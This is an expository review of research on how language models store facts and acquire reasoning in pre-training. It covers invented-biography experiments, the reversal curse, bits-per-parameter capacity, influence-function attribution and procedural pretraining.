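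None of these studies measures what percentage of tokens benefit. Older figures give a loose upper limit of 44%, since GPT-3's first guess was right for the other 56% of tokens in web text without any written reasoning. Some of that 44% are like "student" in Wei's sentence. But tokens don't contribute equally to training. Those that a model already predicts with 99% confidence barely change its parameters, so most of the change comes from the hard ones. These include unguessable tokens, which produce large corrections however long training continues, and the studies do not separate them from tokens that a model could have worked out.

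## What it takes to store a fact: experiments with invented biographies

A model can't work out a stranger's date of birth by reasoning, so one that predicts it correctly must have stored it. The two views disagree about what that takes. Ordinary web text is poorly suited to testing them, because a model that can name Abraham Lincoln's birthplace may have learned it from a biography or from a quiz page that gave the same question with its answer. In Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people, so that they controlled every sentence a model would see about those people.

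### One biography or five

A program gave each person a unique name and picked a birth date, birth city, university, degree subject and employer at random. The sixth attribute, the city of work, was the location of the employer's headquarters. The program then wrote a biography of six sentences, one for each attribute, choosing every sentence from about 50 templates.

Allen-Zhu and Li trained a GPT-2-type network with 124 million parameters from random weights, using ordinary next-token prediction on 540 passes through the biographies. After that, it correctly predicted the first token of an attribute in a biography more than 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people ("What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?") and tested it on the other half. The fine-tuning showed the model how such questions work, and the test answers were all in biographies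 it could already reproduce.

When each person had one biography, with the sentences always in the same order, the model answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly. A network of 682 million parameters failed too, even after going through the biographies 1,350 times, but varying the biographies fixed the problem. The table shows the results for different versions of the biographies, all with the same training settings.

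| Biographies of each person | Correct answers about the other half |
|---|---|
| One, with the sentences in the same order for everybody | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, all in the same order | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

### Reciting without answering

The loss explains how a model can recite a text and still fail to answer questions about it. In the fixed order, the model reaches the employer's name after seeing the person's name, birth date, birth city, university and subject. There are 200 × 12 × 28 = 67,200 possible birth dates and 200 cities, or about 13 million combinations for 100,000 people, so more than 99% of them have a unique combination. A model can therefore predict "Meta" from "October 2, 1996" and "Princeton" and ignore the name. Its loss is as low as if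 it had learned who works for Meta. But the question gives only the name, so a model that learned to ignore the name can't answer it.

Allen-Zhu and Li confirmed this with probes, simple classifiers that predict an attribute from the network's internal values at a given point in the text. With one biography per person, a probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time until the token just before the employer, where its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. With five varied biographies, probes could predict all six attributes almost perfectly before the text had mentioned any of them. Birth dates were the exception in the one-biography model, which answered 33% of the questions about them correctly. This fits the explanation, because the birth date always came right after the name, so the name was the only available clue. Shuffling the sentences puts every attribute right after the name some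 of the time.

This is close to what the exercise view predicts, but two other results complicate it. In one, the researchers mixed the questions and answers about half of the people into pre-training instead of saving them for later. Accuracy on the other half reached 86.6%, even though each person had only one biography. In the other, they added 100,000 "celebrities" with five varied biographies each. Accuracy on the original people, whose single biographies had not changed, rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books instead did not have this effect.

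So a fact need not appear in many forms if the model has trained on similar facts that do. The model learned to attach attributes to names from the celebrities' biographies, and it then did the same for everybody else. Real training text is full of famous people whom many writers describe in different words, which is one reason to expect real models to do much better than 9.7%. In these experiments, though, the model saw even the biographies with a single wording more than once.

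### The reversal curse

Even the shuffled biographies all begin with the person's name, so a model trained on them only practises going from the name to the facts. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *The Reversal Curse*, tested whether a model trained in one direction could answer in the other. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on 30 invented facts such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each that kept the description before the name. The largest version could then supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the name came first in training, the model scored 50.0% in the same direction and zero in reverse, where it gave the right name no higher probability than a random one.

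Berglund and colleagues also asked GPT-4 about real celebrities. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of the time, but given the parent, it could name the famous child only 33% of the time. For instance, it could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but not Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. The researchers suspect that web pages mostly name the celebrity before the parent.

Training a model to predict B after A strengthens whatever leads from A to B, but no term in the loss rewards predicting A from B. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026), in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, tested whether this missing practice is why models fail on reversed facts. After ordinary next-token training, their models still scored near zero on reversed facts, although many other facts in the training data appeared in both directions. The researchers then placed a copy of each sentence, with some words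 blanked out, before the full sentence, so that the model sometimes had to restore a name from the words that followed it. With this change, a 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 got 45.0% of reversed facts about invented celebrities right. Accuracy fell back to zero if the blanks never covered the name needed as the test answer. Measurements inside the network suggested that it stored the two directions of a fact separately.

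That is hard to reconcile with how people read. But the curse is also a problem for the stronger form of the exercise view. As Berglund and colleagues point out, people often state the same fact in both orders, so a model that had become a good learner should raise the probability of "B is A" after training on "A is B". GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement in its prompt, so the model has the skill, but training doesn't apply it to what is stored in the parameters.

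Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse persists even with trillions of training tokens, because a few names account for a large share of mentions and most names are rare. To fix this, they train on every text a second time with the words in reverse order but names kept intact. Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023) includes a check from May 2024 in which GPT-4 and Llama 3 still failed at such reverse look-ups.

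More recent models do much better, though a gap remains. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the preceding passage, then asked plain questions about the stored facts. Without reasoning first, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of the questions that ran in the same direction as the passage and 74% of the reversed ones. Reasoning first narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2. Reversed questions were no harder than the others when they were multiple-choice, so the models could recognise answers they failed to produce.

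Despite these scores, next-token training may still teach facts in only one direction. The web may well state many Wikipedia facts in both orders, and models still scored near zero in the experiments of Coda-Forno and colleagues, where the tested facts appeared in only one order. The newest models in the Wikipedia test were GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, and later ones may have narrowed the gap further. Researchers have also found ways to address the cause. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, changed the fine-tuning data and raised the score of a model with 1 billion parameters from near zero to 50%. Wang and Sun (2026), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, overcame the curse with a different network design and no specially prepared data.

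The same Wikipedia test found the gap between reciting and answering in models trained on real text. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning they could not reliably recall a quarter to a third of those facts. Recall counted as reliable if the model could answer in both directions and in more than one phrasing. The gap was wider for rare facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least visited pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those.

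### How many bits a parameter holds

We can compare what a model has stored with what it has read by counting both in bits. A choice among n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits. For an invented person, the birth date takes 16.04 bits, the birth city 7.64, the university 8.23, the subject 6.64 and the employer 8.04. The pronoun, also chosen at random, takes 1 more. The city of work adds nothing, because it follows from the employer. The total is about 47.6 bits, the figure that *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) gives for one such biography, excluding the name.

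Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained networks of many sizes on biographies of up to 20 million invented people. They used each network's accuracy to calculate the minimum number of bits it must have stored, then divided that by its number of parameters. The result was close to 2 bits per parameter across different depths, widths and kinds of data. At that rate, a network with 100 million parameters can store the facts about roughly 4 million people.

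Reaching 2 bits per parameter took about 1,000 exposures to each fact, mostly in different wordings. With 100 exposures, the capacity fell to about 1 bit per parameter. When seven of every eight training tokens were junk, a network with 100 exposures to each useful fact stored about a twentieth as much useful knowledge as it did without the junk. With 1,000 exposures, the loss was only a factor of 1.3. When a special token was put in front of the useful text, much as a web address might mark a page from Wikipedia, the network learned by itself that this source was worth storing, and the twentyfold loss shrank to a twofold one.

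Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, arrived at about 3.6 bits per parameter with a different method. They trained small networks, with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters, on strings of random tokens. Such strings have no pattern to learn, so any improvement in prediction has to come from memory. For N strings of S tokens from a list of V, the number of memorised bits is

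M = N × S × log₂ V − L,

where L is the total loss on those strings, with logarithms to base 2. Their strings had 64 tokens from a list of 2,048, so each contained 64 × 11 = 704 bits. If a trained network gives every correct token a probability of one half, L is 64 bits per string and the network has memorised the other 640. Morris and colleagues increased the number of strings until M stopped growing, and took the maximum as the network's capacity.

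Much of the difference between 2 and 3.6 bits per parameter probably comes from what each team counted. Morris and colleagues count every improvement in predicting the next token of a string from the tokens before it, so the network only has to recite, never to answer a question. Allen-Zhu and Li count only the facts, but their networks also have to learn English sentences and hundreds of templates, which use parameters without adding to the count. The amount of repetition also differs. A network with 6.9 million parameters is full after about 36,000 random strings, and a training run of the length Morris and colleagues used would repeat each of those strings more than 50,000 times. But Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their own figure above 2.

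Morris and colleagues also write that the lower estimate came from quantization, which means storing each parameter with fewer digits. But Allen-Zhu and Li measured 2 bits per parameter before any quantization. They then found that rounding the parameters to 8 bits did not reduce this capacity, while rounding to 4 bits reduced it to 0.7. Capacity also seems to depend on the task, since *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per parameter for small transformers that memorised random labels. All three measurements are within a factor of five of one another and far below the 16 bits commonly used to store a parameter.

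### Seventy billion parameters and fifteen trillion tokens

Counting all 16 bits of each parameter gives roughly Patel's figure of 0.07 bits per token for the larger Llama 3. At 2 bits per parameter, the same model can store 140 billion bits. Spread over 15 trillion training tokens, that is about 0.009 bits per token, or one bit for every 107 tokens. An invented biography averages 73 tokens, so its share of the capacity would be 0.68 bits, but its content takes 47.6. If all the training text were that dense and never repeated itself, the model could store about one biography in 70, or one in 39 at 3.6 bits per parameter.

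Web text contains a lot of repetition, and much of it states no facts. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that English Wikipedia and all English textbooks together hold less than 14 billion bits of knowledge, a tenth of what this model could store. So the model's parameters can't hold most of its training text, but they have more than enough room for the knowledge in an encyclopedia.

Exposure may be the tighter limit. At 1,000 exposures, one biography takes 73,000 tokens of training. Fifteen trillion tokens would then cover about 205 million people, or 10 billion bits, and leave 93% of the model's capacity unused. At 100 exposures, the model could hold 70 billion bits, and the same number of tokens would be enough to fill it. Real facts vary greatly in how often they appear, so a real model presumably stores the common ones reliably and many rare ones badly or not at all.

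How a network handles text it can't memorise matters for the exercise view. Morris and colleagues repeated their experiment with real web text. The network memorised small sets of passages more or less whole. Once a set held more information than the network had room for, the network memorised less of the individual passages and began to get better at predicting passages it had never seen. One explanation they mention is that a network without room to store passages separately has to save space by using what the passages have in common. A model trained on 15 trillion tokens sees far more information than it has room to store.

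Tests of finished models also link factual knowledge to model size. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, put about 1,300 factual questions, many of them very obscure, to 93 models with between 135 million and 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose steadily with the logarithm of the parameter count, closely enough for Li to estimate a model's size from its answers to within a factor of about three. Newer models did not score detectably higher than older ones of the same size, even though small models have improved quickly at reasoning. This supports Karpathy's suggestion that knowledge and skill are separate products of pre-training, but it does not show that models of a given size have stored as many facts as they can.

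### Studying a document

Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion parameters and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. It should be able to store 16 billion bits, more than Wikipedia and the textbooks contain. Yet its base version correctly answers only 7.4% of 3,449 obscure questions whose answers are in Wikipedia, even though it was almost certainly trained on Wikipedia more than once. In *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading*, Lin, Berges and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.1 8B to compare ways of teaching a model the contents of a document.

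In their own method, the model first reads an article and proposes ways of studying it, such as putting the events on a timeline, linking a new fact to something familiar, or making up a quiz. It then carries out each proposal separately, and the resulting texts become training data for ordinary next-token prediction. The researchers compared this with rereading the articles, paraphrasing them, and writing questions and answers about them. Each method that generated new text produced about 4 billion words.

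| What the model trained on | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing further | 7.4% |
| The articles themselves, repeatedly | 15.9% |
| Paraphrases | 25.7% |
| Generated questions and answers | 47.9% |
| Active reading, with no knowledge of the test | 63.3% |
| Active reading, knowing what kind of test to expect | 66.3% |

The original model scored 65.9% with the right article in its prompt, so after training it did as well from memory as it had with the article. It still fell well short of a stronger model, which scored 90.6% with the article. On questions about company accounts, the same methods helped with looking up figures, but a model with the document in its prompt remained well ahead on questions that also required reasoning.

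Lin and colleagues checked whether active reading did better because its texts mentioned more of the answers, but the generated questions covered slightly more of them. The questions also resembled one another much more closely than the active-reading texts did. Variety is therefore the most likely explanation, as it was for the invented biographies, although the researchers did not vary it independently of everything else. Active reading also did not need a larger model to write the texts. The 8-billion-parameter model learned slightly less from material written by a 70-billion-parameter model (62.3%) than from its own.

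The method became less effective as the number of articles grew. The researchers fixed this by raising the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the parameters, and mixing in much more ordinary pre-training text. They then applied the method to all 6 million Wikipedia articles and generated a trillion tokens, more than 200 for every word in the originals. The model trained on these tokens four times, alongside an equal amount of ordinary text. Its score on the full set of obscure questions, not all of which come from Wikipedia, rose from 7.3% to 23.5%. Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters scored 17.1%, and DeepSeek-V3 with 671 billion scored 24.9%. So the link Li found between model size and knowledge of rare facts partly reflects how models are usually trained, and an 8-billion-parameter model can store far more than it usually learns.

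These experiments weaken the reading view but don't refute it. A model can store billions of facts in its parameters and use them to answer questions worded in ways it never saw in training. The most effective method here also resembles how a good student studies a chapter. But the student in Karpathy's comparison learns a good deal from reading the exposition once, while a model trained once on a text in its original wording may retain very little that it can use. For an important document, a developer has to train the model on it repeatedly in different wordings, or keep the facts outside the parameters.

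## Which training documents a model draws on for facts and for reasoning

The reading and exercise views differ on which pages help a model calculate the slope of a line. An experimenter could test a page by removing it from the training text, retraining the model and checking whether the answer had become less likely. Doing this for millions of pages would take too much computation, so researchers estimate the outcome instead.

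### Influence functions

An influence function estimates how a model's output would change if one training document counted slightly more. It began as a technique in statistics in the 1970s. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) extended it to language models with up to 52 billion parameters, when the previous record was a vision network with 300 million. For a document x and an answer with log-probability f, the influence is

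I(x) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(x, θ),

where θ stands for the model's parameters. The last term, ∇L, is a list with one number per parameter, which gives how fast the document's loss rises as that parameter rises. Training moves the parameters the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The first term, ∇f, gives the same information for the log-probability of the answer. H measures how sharply the loss on the whole training set curves, and its inverse shrinks any change that the rest of the text would resist.

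Suppose a model has one parameter. Raising it by one unit would lower the document's loss by 2 and raise the answer's log-probability by 3, and the curvature H is 100. The influence is −3 × (1/100) × (−2) = 0.06, so a small extra weight ε on the document would raise the answer's log-probability by about 0.06ε. A negative influence would mean the document made the answer less likely. For a model with 7 billion parameters, H has about 49 billion billion entries, so researchers have to approximate it.

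### Eighty questions and five million documents

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters. Scoring the whole training set for a single question would take about as much computation as pre-training, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents of 512 tokens each, about 2.5 billion tokens in total, from all stages of pre-training.

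Each model got 40 factual and 40 reasoning questions. The factual questions asked for facts ranging from the name of the world's tallest mountain to the year the Beinecke Library opened, and each model answered half of its set correctly. Twenty of the reasoning questions, the same for both models, asked for the slope of a line through two points. The other twenty were two-step arithmetic problems such as (7 − 4) × 7 for the smaller model and equations such as 5x + 21 = 91 for the larger one. The models could solve at least 80% of such problems by writing out the steps, and the researchers measured the training documents' influence on the whole written solution.

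They then searched the 500 most influential documents for each question (the top 0.01%) for its answer. For reasoning questions, they also counted the answer as found if all the steps appeared across separate documents, such as 7 − 4 = 3 in one and 3 × 7 = 21 in another.

| Questions whose answer was in the top 500 documents | 7 billion parameters | 35 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Factual | 55% | 30% |
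| Reasoning | 7.4% | 0% |

The 7.4% is two questions, although two out of 40 would be 5%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure.

For the question about the tallest mountain, the documents ranked 1, 4, 6 and 7 all state the answer, and the top-ranked one is a trivia list that includes almost the same question. For (5 − 3) × 12, the second-ranked document is a worksheet on the order of operations. This worksheet is among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so it can't be useful mainly because it contains 5 − 3.

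The slope questions are the clearest example. The line through (93, 28) and (74, 47), for instance, has a slope of (47 − 28) / (74 − 93) = −1. Documents that show how to calculate a slope, as a formula or in code, appeared in the top 100 for 16 of the 20 questions with the smaller model and for all 20 with the larger one. One is a short JavaScript function that takes two points and returns the equation of the line through them.

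Ruis and colleagues also compared the influence scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document's influence on one reasoning problem strongly predicted its influence on others of the same type. Scores for different factual questions were mostly uncorrelated. To check whether similar wording explained the correlation between reasoning problems, the researchers repeated the experiment with questions that look alike but require no calculation, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" Scores for these questions were mostly uncorrelated too. Some of the correlation between the real problems seemed to come from how the solutions were laid out.

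After an adjustment for the amount of information in each answer, individual documents generally influenced reasoning less than factual answers. This suggests that the model may draw a little from each of many documents when it reasons. But in the larger model, the influence on reasoning was also slightly more concentrated in the top-ranked documents, which is evidence against that explanation. Ruis and colleagues think this concentration may be noise, because the top document for the question with the most extreme result was unrelated to the question.

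### How far to trust the estimates

The sample omits most of the training text, so it might have missed rare documents that were decisive. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely for such simple mathematics. For 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, they found documents in the sample that contained the answer to a step but ranked outside the top 500.

Repetition is harder to rule out as an explanation. So many pages contain 5 − 3 = 2 that no single page would have much influence, even on a model that had memorised the sum. In tests with invented facts, *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) finds that redundancy makes it harder to trace an output to its source. Yet the height of Everest is also on many pages, and four of the top seven documents state it. Memorised sums might account for some of the arithmetic results, but they are a poor explanation for slopes between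 arbitrary pairs of points.

The estimates are also rough. The approximation treats the network's layers as independent and ignores the attention parameters, which a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in the text. As a check, Ruis and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension questions, some of which involve arithmetic. The model's accuracy was 57% when they left out 2,000 random examples and 38% when they left out the 2,000 that the estimates ranked as most influential. A similar check on pre-training data would have taken far too much computation.

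Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, are more pessimistic about influence functions. In one test they fine-tuned Llama 2 on a few harmful examples among many harmless ones, then used three influence methods to find the example most responsible for a harmful answer. When 8% of the examples were harmful, the methods picked a harmful one at most 7.3% of the time. Simply comparing the model's internal representations of the texts succeeded 97.7% of the time. But on arithmetic problems, the same influence methods picked an example of the right kind of calculation in at least 94% of cases.

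Ruis and colleagues used an approximation that was not among the three. The arithmetic test also assumes that the most influential example must involve the same kind of calculation, which is the point in dispute. But one of Li and colleagues' explanations for the failures, that a change in the parameters need not produce a corresponding change in behaviour, applies to every influence function.

### Taking the documents away

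With small models, researchers can remove text and retrain. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 152 million parameters on equal amounts of web text and computer-generated arithmetic. The arithmetic included single operations and two-step problems that multiply first and then add. They tested the network on 200 problems in the opposite order, such as adding 45 to 7 and multiplying the result by 3. It eventually solved all 200, and since its training text contained no problems in that order, it can't have copied whole solutions.

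The researchers then went back to a point in training where the network solved only 17 of the problems and continued from there, leaving out a different type of text each time. They averaged the results over three runs.

| Text removed | Problems solved, out of 200 |
|---|---|
| A random selection | 148 |
| Worked examples in the format of the test | 0 |
| Single sums, such as 88 × 2 = 176 | 126 |
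| The same kind of worked calculation, as computer code | 139 |
| The same kind of worked calculation, in ordinary sentences | 143.7 |

Worked examples mattered much more than isolated sums, as Ruis and colleagues would expect. But the code and the sentences also went through calculations step by step, and they could not replace the worked examples. Removing the worked examples took away both practice and the network's only examples of how to lay out an answer, so the experiment can't separate the two effects. It is still evidence against the idea that practising a procedure in one form is enough for using it in any other, at least in so small a network. Larger models may transfer more, since *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* found that they draw on documents more abstractly related to what they write.

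Lee and colleagues also compared influence estimates with the results of retraining. Over 100-step stretches of training, the correlations between the two were 0.86 to 0.99, but over the full training of a network with 86 million parameters, the correlation was only about 0.2. A passage's rank in one run barely predicted its rank in another, while the pattern across types of text stayed much the same. Their influence method differs from the one used on Command R, but the result is a reason to give more weight to the kinds of document that Ruis and colleagues found than to the rank of any one worksheet.

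Both studies also found that influential text can do harm. Worked examples and single sums were over-represented among both the most helpful and the most harmful passages. Documents from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites, were about ten times as common at the top of the rankings for Command R's reasoning as in the training data, and the pattern was similar at the bottom. Ruis and colleagues suggest that developers could concentrate on text that demonstrates varied procedures instead of trying to cover every case. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) cautions that the examples with the most influence on a model's past training may not be the best ones to train it on next.

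### Learning a method from a page

A student who finds the slope formula in a textbook and applies it to new points has learned it by reading. Of the 20 slope documents that Ruis and colleagues identified by hand, 13 gave the calculation as an equation and 7 as code. The reading view is therefore consistent with much of the Command R study, provided it allows a model to learn methods as well as facts. According to *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in language models, there is no clear boundary between memorising and generalising.

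The study is stronger evidence against a narrower claim, that a model reasons by looking up stored solutions. It offers less support for the strong exercise view, which expects practice to carry over between subjects. Documents that influenced one type of problem did not usually influence another to a similar degree, and the pages that influenced slope problems were about slopes. Code influenced all the tasks, which might reflect a more general benefit, but the study did not establish what the models gained from it. A direct test would compare pages that only state a method with pages that only apply it.

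### Counting phrases in the whole corpus

Phrase counts avoid the problem of sampling. Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, studied Pythia, a family of models with up to 12 billion parameters, whose training text of about 207 billion tokens is open to researchers. They paired short phrases from test questions with related phrases from the answers, then counted the documents that contained both. This gives an estimate of how strongly the training text links the two:

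P(answer phrase | question phrase) = documents with both phrases / documents with the question phrase.

If "tallest mountain" occurred in 10,000 documents and 2,000 of those also mentioned Mount Everest, the estimate would be 0.2. The researchers then checked whether the model's probabilities ranked the answer phrases in the same order as these estimates.

On trivia questions, the rank correlation exceeded 0.35 for the best choice of phrase length and grew with model size. It was weaker on MMLU, a broad exam, where it shrank as models grew. The researchers found no significant correlation for translation or for GSM8K's school word problems. Larger models translated better and also produced more phrase pairs that appear in no training document.

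The trivia result agrees with what Ruis and colleagues found for facts. The word problems are weak evidence about reasoning, because the Pythia models solved fewer than 5% of them. Translation is better evidence, because translations improved when the training text contained more of the relevant phrase pairs, but the model's probabilities did not follow the counts. Wang and colleagues conclude that the additional text helped the models generalise, which we would also expect on the exercise view. However, phrase counts can't directly identify pages that demonstrate a procedure, since a page that works out a different slope may share hardly any phrases with the question.

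### The order in which mathematical skills appear

Schools teach addition before fractions, but training data presents both to a language model in no particular order. Mishra, Poesia and Goodman (2024), in *From Next-Token to Mathematics*, tested versions of Pythia, Amber and OLMo 2 saved during pre-training. The 4,900 test problems were new and covered 44 skills from the Common Core, the mathematics curriculum of most American states, from kindergarten to eighth grade. A program generated each problem in symbols, and GPT-4 put it into words. GPT-4 then translated the words back into symbols, and the researchers discarded any problem whose answer had changed.

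On average, the models learned skills from earlier grades sooner, although nobody had arranged the training text by grade. Each skill improved gradually. The order may arise because harder skills build on easier ones, as the exercise view suggests. But easy problems also take fewer steps and are probably more common on the web, so we can't determine the cause from the order alone.

The exceptions are more informative. Models learned to calculate powers, a sixth-grade skill, very early, which Mishra and colleagues attribute to small powers of small numbers being easy to memorise. The models also learned decimals before fractions. Adding 0.28 and 0.45 looks much like adding 28 and 45, whereas 7/3 + 2/5 first requires a common denominator, which gives 35/15 + 6/15 = 41/15. The way models split numbers into tokens may also have made decimals easier. Recall and calculation can therefore both contribute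 to measured mathematical ability.

Mishra and colleagues also asked follow-up questions that changed a number in a problem or added a condition. As the models learned to solve more of the original problems, they also answered more of the follow-ups correctly, where remembering the original answer would not have helped. The gap between the two scores tended to widen during training, perhaps because the problems that models learn to solve later have harder follow-ups.

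## Training first on data that contains no facts

A model that learns to calculate slopes from a worksheet may have learned by practicing on the problems or by reading the method stated there. Researchers can remove this ambiguity by first training a model on sequences that contain no facts about the world. Only the exercise view predicts that this training will help.

### Summaries learned from nonsense

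Krishna, Bigham and Lipton (2021) ran an early test in *Does Pretraining for Summarization Require Knowledge Transfer?* They made up 5,000 three-letter words, such as "aaa", "baa" and "caa", and used a program to form sentences from them at random. The program also produced a "summary" of each document through simple operations, such as copying the first sentence or every sentence containing a certain keyword. The researchers trained a small T5 network on 100,000 of these pairs, then fine-tuned it on real summaries. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same network from random weights and from the weights of the standard T5, which had trained on real text. The scores below measure how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

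| Material to summarise | Random weights | Nonsense first | Real text first |
|---|---|---|---|
| News articles, longer summaries | 9.9 | 35.2 | 39.4 |
| Basketball statistics | 4.0 | 39.1 | 37.5 |
| News articles, very short summaries | 15.5 | 20.4 | 29.2 |
| Film reviews | 10.2 | 15.7 | 24.7 |

Training first on nonsense gave the network an average of 95% of the usual gain on the first two tasks and 37% on the other two, where summaries are only about 30 tokens long.

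Much of this benefit seems to come from learning to copy. In one exercise, the network received a nonsense document with its sentences shuffled and had to write it out in the original order. Random sentences give no clue to their order, so the network could learn little except how to copy them. This exercise alone raised the score on longer news summaries to 28.6. When the network had to output only the sentences' numbers instead of their text, the score was 7.2. An older type of network with a built-in copying mechanism scored 29.7 starting from random weights and gained nothing from training on nonsense first.

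Krishna and colleagues attribute the benefit to better starting values for the parameters, not to any transfer of knowledge. Training the network to predict the second half of a nonsense document from the first half, which is impossible, still raised its basketball score from 4.0 to 33.7. That gain is hard to explain except by better starting values. But these networks went straight from nonsense to fine-tuning, so the experiment does not show whether those values would still help a model that went on to train on billions of tokens of real text.

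### A stack of numbers before English

In *Procedural Pretraining*, Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) first trained networks on procedural data, which is generated by simple algorithms, and then gave the same networks ordinary training on language, code or mathematics.

One of the tasks simulates a stack, a list that a program can change only at the top. A number in the input means "put this on top", and P means "remove whatever is on top". An example input is 4 7 P 2 9.

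| Input so far | Stack, from top to bottom |
|---|---|
| 4 | 4 |
| 4 7 | 7 4 |
| 4 7 P | 4 |
| 4 7 P 2 | 2 4 |
| 4 7 P 2 9 | 9 2 4 |

After a separator, the model has to predict the final stack, 9 2 4, and only these three tokens count towards the loss. There are 100 possible numbers, so a model that has learned nothing has a loss of about 4.6 on each token. Once it has learned that the answer comes from the input, four candidates remain and the loss falls to 1.39. Copying the input backwards correctly gives 9 and 2, but then gives 7 instead of 4. To predict 4 with confidence, the model has to account for P removing the 7. The numbers are random in every sequence, so memorizing earlier sequences doesn't help.

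The researchers first tested very small networks, most with only two layers, on tasks that required a single skill. In a recall task, the network saw 30 pairs of symbols and then had to name the partner of one symbol. Networks without a procedural stage got 11% right, and those first trained on nested brackets got 98%. The benefit disappeared when the researchers shuffled the symbols within the procedural sequences, so it came from the structure of the sequences. But training first on the stack task lowered accuracy at sorting numbers from 83% to 21%.

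For larger models, Jiang and colleagues used three other tasks: sorting a list, removing duplicates from it, and merging two lists without duplicates. A network with 124 million parameters first trained on 2.1 million procedural tokens, 0.3% of the 655 million tokens of web text used in the ordinary run. It then needed 55% of the web text to reach the same loss as a network that skipped the procedural stage. With computer code in place of web text, the figure was 67%, and with mathematics problems it was 86%. The largest model tested, with 1.3 billion parameters, started with 82 million procedural tokens and then needed 66% of the web text or 75% of the code.

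These savings correspond to a small change in the loss. When the 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on all the web text, the procedural stage lowered its perplexity from 28.8 to 27.3. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so the loss fell from 3.36 to 3.31. The loss falls so slowly late in training that a reduction of 0.05 takes about 2 billion tokens. Saving a third of the text therefore doesn't mean that the procedural stage taught the model a third of what it would have learned from text. Gains on other tests were also small. For example, accuracy on a set of easy science questions rose from 37.3% to 38.2%.

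The comparison may also overstate the benefit of the procedural stage. The 124-million-parameter network was trained on only about five tokens of web text per parameter, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was trained on nearly 1,900. The researchers also started the web-text training at the full learning rate, although developers usually raise the rate gradually at first. Starting at the full rate may harm a network with random weights more than one that has already had training of any kind.

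### Which parts of the network carry the benefit

In each layer of a transformer, a component called the MLP follows attention and processes each position in the text separately. Jiang and colleagues kept the procedurally trained weights in one of these two parts, reset the rest to random values, and continued with ordinary training. For pure code, keeping only attention worked best. For English, keeping only the MLPs worked best, and reduced the web text needed from 55% to 42%. Keeping both was best for code with comments and for mathematics problems in words.

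The result for English is puzzling, because many researchers believe that the MLPs store a model's facts, and procedural data contains no facts. Perhaps the MLPs learn some general way of handling tokens that helps the model learn from ordinary text later, but the experiment doesn't show what it is.

### Brackets that cross

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) is less open to the doubt about the learning rate, because it raised the rate gradually in both stages. It also compared a first stage on artificial strings of brackets with an equally long one on ordinary web text. In a nested string such as ({}), the most recently opened bracket has to close first. In a crossing string such as ({)}, every bracket still has to close, but the order doesn't matter. English also has dependencies between distant words, as in "the keys to the cabinet are", where the verb has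 to agree with "keys".

Training first on strings of nested or crossing brackets prepared a 160-million-parameter model for web text better than starting with web text did, and crossing brackets worked best. Hu and colleagues had predicted this from theory. Crossing brackets have the long-range structure of language, but a transformer can handle them by counting the open brackets of each type, a method it can learn reliably and extend to longer strings. Nested strings with several types of bracket also require it to track the order in which the brackets opened.

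Random strings made the later loss worse, and so did strings that repeated themselves, such as 123123. Imitations that matched the frequencies of single brackets, pairs or triples in the crossing strings, but didn't follow the rule, worked less well than the real strings. Even data that helped became harmful in large amounts, and the best amount of crossing brackets was only about 30 million tokens.

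A 1-billion-parameter model trained first on crossing brackets needed 33% fewer tokens in total to reach the same final loss as an ordinary run. It was also better overall at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, although the smaller model's scores fell on some types of grammar.

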